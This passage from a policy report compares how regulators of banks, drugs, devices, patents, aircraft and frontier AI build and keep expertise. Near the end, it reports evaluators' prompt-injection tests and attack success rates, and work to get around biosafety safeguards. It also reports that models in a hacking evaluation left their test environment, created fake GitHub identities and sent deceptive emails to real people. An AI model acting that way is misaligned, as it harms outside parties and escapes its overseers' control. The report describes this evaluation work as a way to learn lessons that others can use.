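The understatement in Germany occurred even though supervisors had examined and approved each model. Their evidence came from banks that gained from a particular answer. The interest rates were better evidence because a bank loses money when it sets them too low. Other regulators can look for similar figures that a company produces for its own decisions and would lose money by getting wrong. They can also limit how much the company's estimate counts. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. This floor limits the damage from a bad model, but it also reduces a bank's reward for building a good one.

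### AI without a request for information

The US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they would issue a request for information about it "in the near future". The OCC repeated the plan in its spring risk report, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on July 9. By early December, there was no public sign that the agencies had issued it. It would be their second request about banks' use of AI. The first, in March 2021, came before most banks had any generative AI.

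US bank regulators have been asking banks about AI privately. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, June 2026) reported that regulators were questioning banks in writing and in conversation, mainly to understand how banks used AI. Examiners were extending existing guidance on models, vendors and consumer protection to cover it, according to Quartz (2026). They also checked whether AI tools drew on data they had no permission to use.

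By October the questions were more pointed. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Fed and two other US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

An examiner who questions a bank privately gets quick answers and can ask for details that the bank would never publish. But a public request would also reach customers, academics and companies that sell AI to banks, and everyone could read the replies.

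On November 4 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers most of what SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following the same executive order as the FDA, and describes the framework as a "living document" that it will update regularly. It says it prepared the text with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has 16 components, from privacy to testing. Its best idea is to rate a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, instead of by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent would generally not count as a model.

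Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework contains considerations for examiners and no requirements for banks. A bank can learn from it what an examiner may ask, but not how good an answer has to be. State bank regulators have a similar guide. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published it in September, with questions, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2.

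### Singapore's review and the ECB's test

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) started by comparing how selected banks managed the risks of AI, including generative AI, in a 2024 review. It published its findings that December in the paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*.

Many of the practices, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and independently validating the riskier ones before use, would be familiar to an American examiner. Banks commonly rated a system on its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it. They were mostly cautious with generative AI, using it to help their own staff and keeping a person involved in decisions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore described the good practices without naming banks, and encouraged other financial companies to consider them.

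In November 2025, about a year and a half after reviewing selected banks, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. The draft keeps the rating by impact, complexity and reliance. It also covers generative AI and AI agents, which the American agencies later called too new to cover.

But MAS compared practices, not results, so it could report that most banks validate high-risk systems before use, but not whether those banks have fewer failures. A practice can be popular because it works or because the same consultants recommend it everywhere. MAS chose the banks itself, so its findings depended less on who wanted to take part than those from the FCA's AI Live Testing in Britain, for which firms volunteer. Even so, the practices of a large bank with its own AI team may not suit a small insurer.

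The ECB has the narrower task of deciding whether a bank may use machine learning to calculate its capital requirements. In July 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. It expects machine learning models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

An examiner can test the second condition. Suppose a bank proposes a neural network to rank company borrowers by risk. Given one company that later defaulted and one that didn't, the network ranks the defaulter as riskier 79% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple regression on the same data. (These numbers are invented.) The bank would struggle to justify a model that few of its staff understand for a gain of one percentage point. If the figures were 88% and 78%, it would have a much better case. The ECB can also see what other banks achieve with simpler models, so a bank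 can't easily make its network look good by comparing it with a poor regression.

Generative AI will make such comparisons harder, because many banks buy it from the same few developers. When ten banks each built their own default model, their attempts were partly independent, and disagreement between the models was a sign that something might be wrong. If ten banks use one developer's model to summarize loan applications, they could all miss the same warning in an applicant's accounts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the summaries are reliable. Supervisors can still learn from differences in how banks set up and check the model, but to find faults in the model itself, they would need to test it directly or get evidence from its developer. New York has put its new office for frontier AI inside its financial regulator, so the same agency will examine banks and deal with AI developers.

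## How agencies keep or lose what they have learned

New York's bank examiners can tell the state's new AI office what they know about models until they leave. After that, the office has to rely on what they wrote down and on the colleagues they trained. An agency that lets a company's employees make some technical judgments needs fewer staff, but fewer of its officials see the evidence.

### Training, sharing and paying reviewers

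New device reviewers at the FDA take courses and work on submissions under supervision before they review alone. The device center also sends staff to visit manufacturers, laboratories and hospitals. "You can't train a generation of reviewers overnight," said Khushboo Sharma, a former operations official in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, in *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026).

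AI specialists are scarce, so the FDA shares them between teams. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which the device center opened in 2020, advises reviewers on software and AI, but the ordinary review team still makes the decision. For the collapsed-lung software, a radiology reviewer might know about portable X-ray machines, while an AI specialist might notice that the company had tuned its model on the test images.

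The drug center set up an AI Council in 2024 to replace a steering committee, a policy working group and a community of practice. The council can make decisions, and the FDA wants it to keep reviewers consistent when they assess AI evidence. M. Khair ElZarrad, who used to run the drug center's medical policy office, would go further. He told the conference Borfitz covered that the divide between the drug and device centers is artificial, and that some of his best experiences at the agency came when people held posts in both at once.

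Companies pay for many of these people through user fees. In fiscal year 2025, a drug application with clinical data cost more than $4 million to file. The FDA negotiates its goals with industry every five years, and Congress then renews the fees. The money helps mainly because it pays for staff. The literature review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites work by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that drug reviews sped up after 1992 because the FDA had more staff, regardless of where the funding came from. It also cites a study by Olson in which a heavier workload slowed reviews.

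For fiscal years 2023 to 2025, the FDA promised to fill 333 jobs funded by drug user fees, and it had filled 282 by December 2025, according to its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. But the agency counts an employee who moves from another FDA job as a hire, so the total can rise while the drug center shrinks, as happened in 2025.

### The dismissals of 2025

On February 15, 2025, the FDA began firing probationary employees, mostly in the device center. A lawyer told RAPS (2025) that about 200 device staff had lost their jobs, half of which user fees helped pay for. Most had joined within the past two years. Press reports said they included people who reviewed AI devices. An agency that has just started hiring AI specialists will have many of them on probation. Within days the FDA was asking some of the dismissed staff to return, about 300 across the agency according to Reuters.

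In late March the health department announced 3,500 more job cuts at the FDA, starting on April 1, and many managers with decades of experience took an early retirement offer. The agency thus lost many of its newest and longest-serving people within a few months. The drug center had 6,044 employees in October 2024 and 4,888 at the end of 2025, a fall of 19%, according to FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation*. The biologics center shrank by 18%. In fiscal year 2025 the drug center lost 1,219 people and gained 126. The year before, it lost 287 and gained 546.

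Rehiring has been slow. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave* reported that the drug center hired people in early 2026 but lost more than it hired. The FDA was trying to fill about 2,200 jobs in mid-2026, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 were still open in November. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who used to work at the agency, told PharmaVoice that hiring managers no longer get the applicants they used to. FDA jobs generally pay less than industry jobs and no longer look as secure.

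Turnover among the FDA's leaders makes it harder to plan for any of this. The agency appointed permanent heads of its drug and biologics centers in September 2026, but by December it had an acting commissioner again (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that the FDA plan for attrition. The health department agreed and promised a committee with a detailed action plan. The FDA replied in March 2026 with an account of its hiring efforts, and the recommendation remains open.

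### Review times since the cuts

The FDA has mostly kept to its deadlines, although some measures have worsened:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drug review goals met | 10 of 10 (submitted in fiscal 2024) | 8 of 10 (fiscal 2025, preliminary) |
| Drug decision dates missed | 4% on average | 11% (July–September 2025) |
| Premarket approval decisions on time, in FDA days | 97% (fiscal 2024) | 97% (fiscal 2025, 13 still pending) |
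| Average time to premarket approval, in calendar days | 402 (2025) | 599 (first half of 2026) |
| Average time to 510(k) clearance, in calendar days | About 148 (2025) | About 156 (first half of 2026) |

The drug goals come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The missed dates come from an analysis by the bank RBC, summarized in *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). For devices, the on-time rates come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and the calendar times from MedTech Dive (2026).

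The 599-day average is less alarming than it looks because it covers only 23 devices and a few very slow cases raised it. A device approved in mid-2026 after that long was also filed before the cuts. The 510(k) figure is more reliable because it covers 1,669 devices, and it rose by only about a week.

The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reports an analysis of all 53 new drugs approved in 2025, only two of which took more than 12 months. The analysis leaves out drugs the FDA rejected or hadn't decided on. The article also reports that only 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 were on time, down from a range of 85% to 90%. The 78% figure is probably RBC's approval rate, which counts rejections and missed dates equally against the agency. Rejections rose to 15% of decisions in the third quarter. Jungman wondered whether overworked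 staff might reject an application to gain time, since "it is sometimes easier to get to no than to get to yes."

These figures provide little information about AI submissions, because most of those the drug center received in 2021 were requests to start testing a drug in people, whose review the user-fee goals don't cover. In April 2025, soon after the layoffs, BioCentury's *It’s official* (2025) predicted that the FDA would protect its fee deadlines at the expense of other work. By November, eight leaders of companies and institutions were saying that advice on early and mid-stage development had become slower and worse, according to BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025). They had an interest in the outcome and most sources spoke anonymously, but they were describing the stage where reviewers were seeing most AI.

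Lawyers also told PharmaVoice that newer reviewers sometimes ask questions that seem off target. Some of these may be good questions that a company would rather not answer. Nobody appears to have measured whether the FDA now misses more faults, and the cuts are too recent for any increase to be visible in recalls and safety warnings.

### What experience does to patent examiners

The best evidence on experienced reviewers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, partly by searching for earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001 until June 2008. They compared examiners who worked in the same technical unit:

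| Years at the office | Applications granted | Granted patents that met no rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 72% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 | 77% | 22% | 5.6 |
| 8 or more | 78% | 24% | 4.8 |

Experienced examiners searched less and granted more. They were more than twice as likely as beginners to grant a patent without any rejection. This makes it less likely that they granted more because they were better at spotting the patentable core of an application and persuading the applicant to narrow the claims to it, which normally takes at least one rejection.

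Veterans probably didn't receive easier applications either, because supervisors told Lemley and Sampat that they mostly assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, which is close to random. The researchers also checked what the European Patent Office did with 2,731 of the same inventions. American veterans and beginners were about equally likely to grant patents on inventions the European office had approved, but veterans granted 65% of those it had refused, compared with 54% for beginners. Lemley and Sampat don't assume the European decisions were always correct, but this pattern makes it less likely that veterans granted more patents because they were right more often.

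The study covers only one month of applications, so it can't show how any one examiner changed over a career. Examiners who later left the office weren't noticeably stricter than those who stayed, so departures probably don't explain the pattern. Two of the remaining explanations are that veterans know less about recent technology and that, after four to six years, examiners can usually approve a patent without a senior colleague checking it.

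The third explanation is time. Examiners earn credits for first responses and closed cases, and those at higher grades get fewer hours per credit. For data-processing inventions, a junior examiner had 45.1 hours to earn two credits, while one several grades higher had 31.6. Later research on 1.4 million applications supports this explanation. As examiners got less time per application, they searched less, made fewer of the rejections that take the most work, and granted more patents.

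Patent examiners are rewarded for closing cases, and a bad patent rarely hurts anyone physically, so these results don't mean that the FDA is better off without its veterans. They do suggest that experience won't keep reviews thorough if an agency responds to departures by giving the remaining staff more work. The number of earlier patents that examiners cited also depended heavily on who got the file. Technical unit alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding the individual examiner raised that to 69%. After adjusting for the large number of examiners in the model, the figures were 18% and 53%. An agency could reduce this kind of variation by having two reviewers assess some of the same files and discuss where they disagree.

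### Finding and sharing old files

A veteran may remember that a similar product came in eight years ago, but anyone else has to find the file. Older FDA files include scans that a computer can't search until they are converted to text, and each center has kept its submissions in its own databases. Companies still send trial plans as PDFs, which Sharma calls "electronic paper." Keyword searches also miss files that use different words for the same thing, as the FDA's early counts of AI submissions showed. Names can be hard to search for too. Lemley and Sampat found one patent examiner's name spelled twenty different ways.

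The staff who keep records matter too. Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews* reports that the 2025 layoffs included some who managed new drug applications. Replacing old systems takes years, but Congress funds much of the FDA one year at a time. Vid Desai, the agency's former chief information officer, said at the conference Borfitz covered that late budgets can leave as little as three months to spend a year's money.

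Confidentiality limits what the FDA can do with a file once someone finds it. Suppose one company's unpublished trial showed that its software failed on portable X-ray machines. A reviewer can ask the next company for results on portable machines, but can't say where the idea came from. Since 1997, the law has let the FDA use safety and effectiveness data from a high-risk device's application to approve or reclassify other devices, starting six years after that device was approved. That wait is reasonable for a heart valve but very long for AI software. The FDA still can't use trade secrets or manufacturing methods this way.

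### Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a chatbot built on a large language model. Its uses included summarizing reports of side effects and writing database code, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). The agency hosts Elsa on a secure government cloud and says it is not trained on companies' confidential data.

Early reports on Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, were mixed. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, found that some employees called it accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers. CNN spoke to six current and former employees in July. Three had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, and three said it had invented studies or misdescribed real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative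 AI hallucinates entire studies*. RAPS reported that FDA officials had told a conference in June that Elsa couldn't make things up when it worked from a library of documents. A month later, the agency's head of AI conceded that it could hallucinate. According to Futurism, the health department said CNN had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

At that point Elsa couldn't open companies' submissions, so it couldn't find earlier decisions in them either. The FDA then announced AI agents for premarket reviews in December 2025, and by May 2026 it had connected Elsa to HALO, a platform that brings together the centers' databases. The newer version can convert scanned pages into searchable text and answer questions across datasets. Language models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so complaints about the first version are poor evidence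 about the current one.

If HALO works, a new reviewer could ask which earlier chest X-ray products were tested only at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and get an answer in minutes. The FDA doesn't seem to have published a test of how well HALO answers such questions. A lawyer told PharmaVoice that during inspections AI often flags problem files more reliably than a human auditor, but that is one person's impression of a different task.

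Missed files would be harder to notice than invented studies. Suppose 40 old files are relevant to a reviewer's question, and Elsa returns 27 of them along with three wrong ones. The reviewer can open all 30 and discard the three, but can't tell that Elsa missed 13 others. The FDA could measure how many files Elsa misses by having veterans list the relevant files for a hundred questions and comparing Elsa's answers with their lists. Ideally, it would do this before more veterans leave.

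Elsa also can't retrieve a reason that nobody wrote down, such as why the FDA once asked for a third hospital. The people running these tools have also been leaving. Bilodeau reported that both the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left by July 2026. In September the agency appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

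### Letting manufacturers make the findings

US law lets the FAA authorize people outside the agency to find that a design complies with a safety rule, which saves it from needing thousands more engineers. At a large manufacturer, a unit of employees, still paid by the company, does this under procedures the FAA has approved. For each aircraft system, the company writes a plan for showing compliance, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself. For the rest, a member of the unit checks the tests and analysis and signs the finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA audits the unit.

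Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 employees. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers, in which it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and had it rely on a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

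The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they didn't. A review panel of US and foreign aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing hadn't updated important certification documents to reflect the new design. The panel concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

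Some Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA had other information that they didn't pass on to the agency. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that several of these authorized representatives knew about the test and had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

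The case for delegation is still strong. Company engineers usually know a design better than any official, and most findings are routine. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the FAA should keep the system and improve it. Proposals for private verifiers of frontier models rest on a similar argument about scarce expertise.

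But when a company makes a finding, no FAA engineer has to work through it, so the agency gradually loses practice at judging such designs. That is a reason to delegate what the agency already understands and keep what is new, as the FAA and EASA did when they audited Daedalean's traffic detector themselves. This rule would have been hard to apply to MCAS, which at first looked like a small addition to a familiar aircraft and became dangerous through a late change. So a regulator also needs to reconsider what it has delegated whenever the design changes.

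A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and generally bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions. The FAA also approves individual members of a company's certification unit and gives them advisers inside the agency, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish a unit member through pay or furlough rankings.

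The FDA delegates less. Under its Third Party Review Program, an outside organization can review some 510(k) submissions, but the FDA makes the final decision. The FDA also audits these organizations, and GAO's *Medical Devices* recommended in September 2026 that the agency strengthen its audit policies. An FDA reviewer who saw only the outside organization's conclusion would be in the same position as the Pre-Cert reviewers who got a two-page summary of a company.

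The FAA keeps its own inspectors in practice at little cost by alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing the certificates that declare individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft safe to fly. This arrangement began in September 2025, when the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates, and it allows the agency to compare what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's find.

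## What frontier AI evaluators have learned so far

Like the FAA's inspectors, the US and UK bodies that evaluate frontier models keep up their skills by running their own tests instead of only reading about the tests companies run. But neither body can legally block a release after a bad result, and the US one now publishes very little about American models. The European Union, California and New York rely mainly on documents that developers write.

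| Body | What it gets | What it may do | What the next developer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Models, by agreement | Test and advise | Reports on Chinese models, some draft guidance |
| NSA and other agencies, under a June 2026 order | Models, voluntarily, for up to 30 days | Decide which models the order covers | The order itself |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models, by agreement | Test, advise and publish | Some results and methods |
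| AI Office (EU) | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Demand information, test models, restrict sales, fine | The code of practice, some company summaries |
| California | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Seek penalties in court | Companies' frameworks and model reports |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports | Seek penalties, publish yearly reports | Companies' frameworks and model reports |

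### Testing by agreement

The main American evaluator is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

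According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give the center a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help break into a company's network, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or was trained to refuse. If the version without safeguards completes the break-in, the tester knows that only the safeguards stop the model from helping, and can measure how long they withstand attempts to bypass them.

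By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Its staff have therefore seen how competing developers' models handle the same kinds of task, as bank examiners do with credit models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rate the center's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But no developer or federal agency has to act on its findings.

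The center has also started to acquire tests that will remain after its current staff leave. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark it had built with the center. Its 600 chemistry questions have answers that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about two thirds correctly. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

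Scale's policy head said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do better on familiar questions than on new ones. Scale has an interest in saying this because it sells evaluations, but the problem is real. Questions that evaluators have kept private are still useful for testing the next model.

### Money, leaders and the White House

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer's figure for this year is about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan.

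The center has also lost two leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House committee on China. The head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since.

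In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center should now report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Supporters say the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

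Both sides have a point. The center had little influence on the biggest decisions of the summer, when it was further from the president. But if its findings reach the public only through the White House, they are easier to suppress.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's original report. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

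Despite the halt, NIST has since posted assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user. A developer can learn something about the center's methods from these documents. But Khanna complains that recent assessments of Chinese models leave out propaganda and censorship, although the administration told the center in its AI Action Plan to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate".

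The administration doesn't seem to have explained the halt in any detail. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that a White House spokesperson, asked in June about the center's place in the administration's plans, said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, makes a better case for caution in a letter to the White House. He accepts that foreign governments might steal or tamper with American technology and praises the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). But he still asks the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible", because developers and outside researchers build on its work.

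### Executive Order 14409

The NSA got its role from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, which might be companies that run power grids or hospitals. Under the order, none of this authorizes a licensing requirement.

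In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), think tank researchers annotate the order and point out that its benchmark covers hacking but not, for instance, help with biological weapons. The order allows 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. It applies only to models a company plans to release, although developers often use new models internally first. One of the researchers calls it a mystery that the Commerce Department's center isn't at least a co-leader, given its experience. The order doesn't name the center, but it requires the agencies to consult NIST's director, and Reuters reports that the center has a role in the testing.

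The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and went through it with companies at the White House on August 4, but didn't publish the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models. The government would keep each model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access even for the developer's own employees. Officials told companies to submit models that were close to release.

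Various officials will review the models instead of one office. That may bring in more expertise, but it is a poor way to learn, because if a different group reviews each model, later reviewers may not know why an earlier group was satisfied.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The FDA also writes and applies its own standards, but medical device companies can read those standards and the FDA's summaries of earlier decisions.

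### What Fable and GPT-5.6 had to pass

The government made its two most important decisions about frontier models before the framework existed. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a public version, Claude Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards that route more requests to weaker models. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House and released it on July 9.

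The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote of the AI models the government had restricted that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. By its account, another private company had warned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and the government justified the controls with verbal evidence. Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and had assured it that Fable was safe. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that this process was in some ways worse because the government published no reasons and allowed no appeal.

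CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. The jailbreak may still have been dangerous enough to justify the controls, but without a written explanation, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about security.

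A third developer preparing a similar model that autumn could infer that a jailbreak reported by someone else may get a model blocked, and that stronger safeguards may get it unblocked. But it wouldn't know how strong the safeguards have to be. Anthropic and OpenAI know more because they took part in the negotiations, so the government's decisions gave them an advantage.

Smaller companies have the same problem with the August framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies the White House didn't invite had to guess what it contained. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those that publish their models' weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models.

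### What has to stay secret

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the US AI evaluation framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office first released 132 pages, nearly all redacted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused on October 30 to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement in September.

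The documents the government refused to release include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government claimed three exemptions for it, including Exemption 1, which protects classified information. This is odd because the executive order doesn't classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that in early August a White House official defended keeping it private by saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything unclassified. The government may have classified part of the text since then.

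Some of the secrecy is justified. If test questions leak, developers may train on them, even by accident, and the test stops measuring anything useful. A report on how a model broke into a certain kind of system could help criminals do the same. A published threshold would let a developer adjust a model until it scored just below it. Disclosure could also help foreign intelligence services learn what the NSA can and can't detect.

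These arguments apply much better to some documents than to others:

| Information | Reason to withhold it | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Models could train on them | The subjects, the number of questions and a few retired examples |
| The exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | The kinds of ability that count |
| Security flaws found in testing | Attackers could use them | A description once companies have fixed them |
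| The review procedure | Few, apart from details of secure facilities | Most of it |
| Reasons for a decision | Could reveal any of the above | A short summary without sensitive details |

James Sanders of CNAS notes that evaluators often keep benchmark questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods, including those for hacking tests. In his view, a classified process gives the government more freedom to choose which models to cover but requires much more public trust.

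A useful summary could be as short as this invented example: government testers got past a model's original safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts, and in none of 20 after the developer's changes. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but the next developer would know what kind of test to run. The developer could also see how demanding the reviewers had been, since zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

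### How the UK institute improves its tests

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it publishes more. It has about £66 million a year and more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, by its own count. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so these lists aren't a fair comparison of the two bodies' skill. But other developers can read about the UK institute's findings and check their own models for the same faults.

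Some of the institute's methods have improved through repeated use. In one kind of test, an AI agent handles a task such as sorting email, and an attacker hides an instruction in one of the messages, such as to forward the user's files. In January 2025 the US and UK institutes reported that, on an existing set of these tests, the strongest known attack succeeded against an Anthropic model 11% of the time. After the testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Running only the old tests would have made the model look far safer than it was.

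The testers also repeated each attack, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. Over 25 attempts, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Both lessons are public and apply to any developer's agents.

Repeating a test on successive models can also reveal a trend. The institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse. They needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The second figure gives other developers a rough idea of what good safeguards can achieve, though seven hours is not a legal standard.

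Evaluators have also learned lessons about running tests safely. For hacking evaluations in July 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nolan reports that they created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the test environment, and it is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Because the institute disclosed the incident, other evaluators can add similar controls before they run such tests.

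### What developers send to Brussels

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. A company that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework, which describes how the company will identify and control risks. It also sends a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

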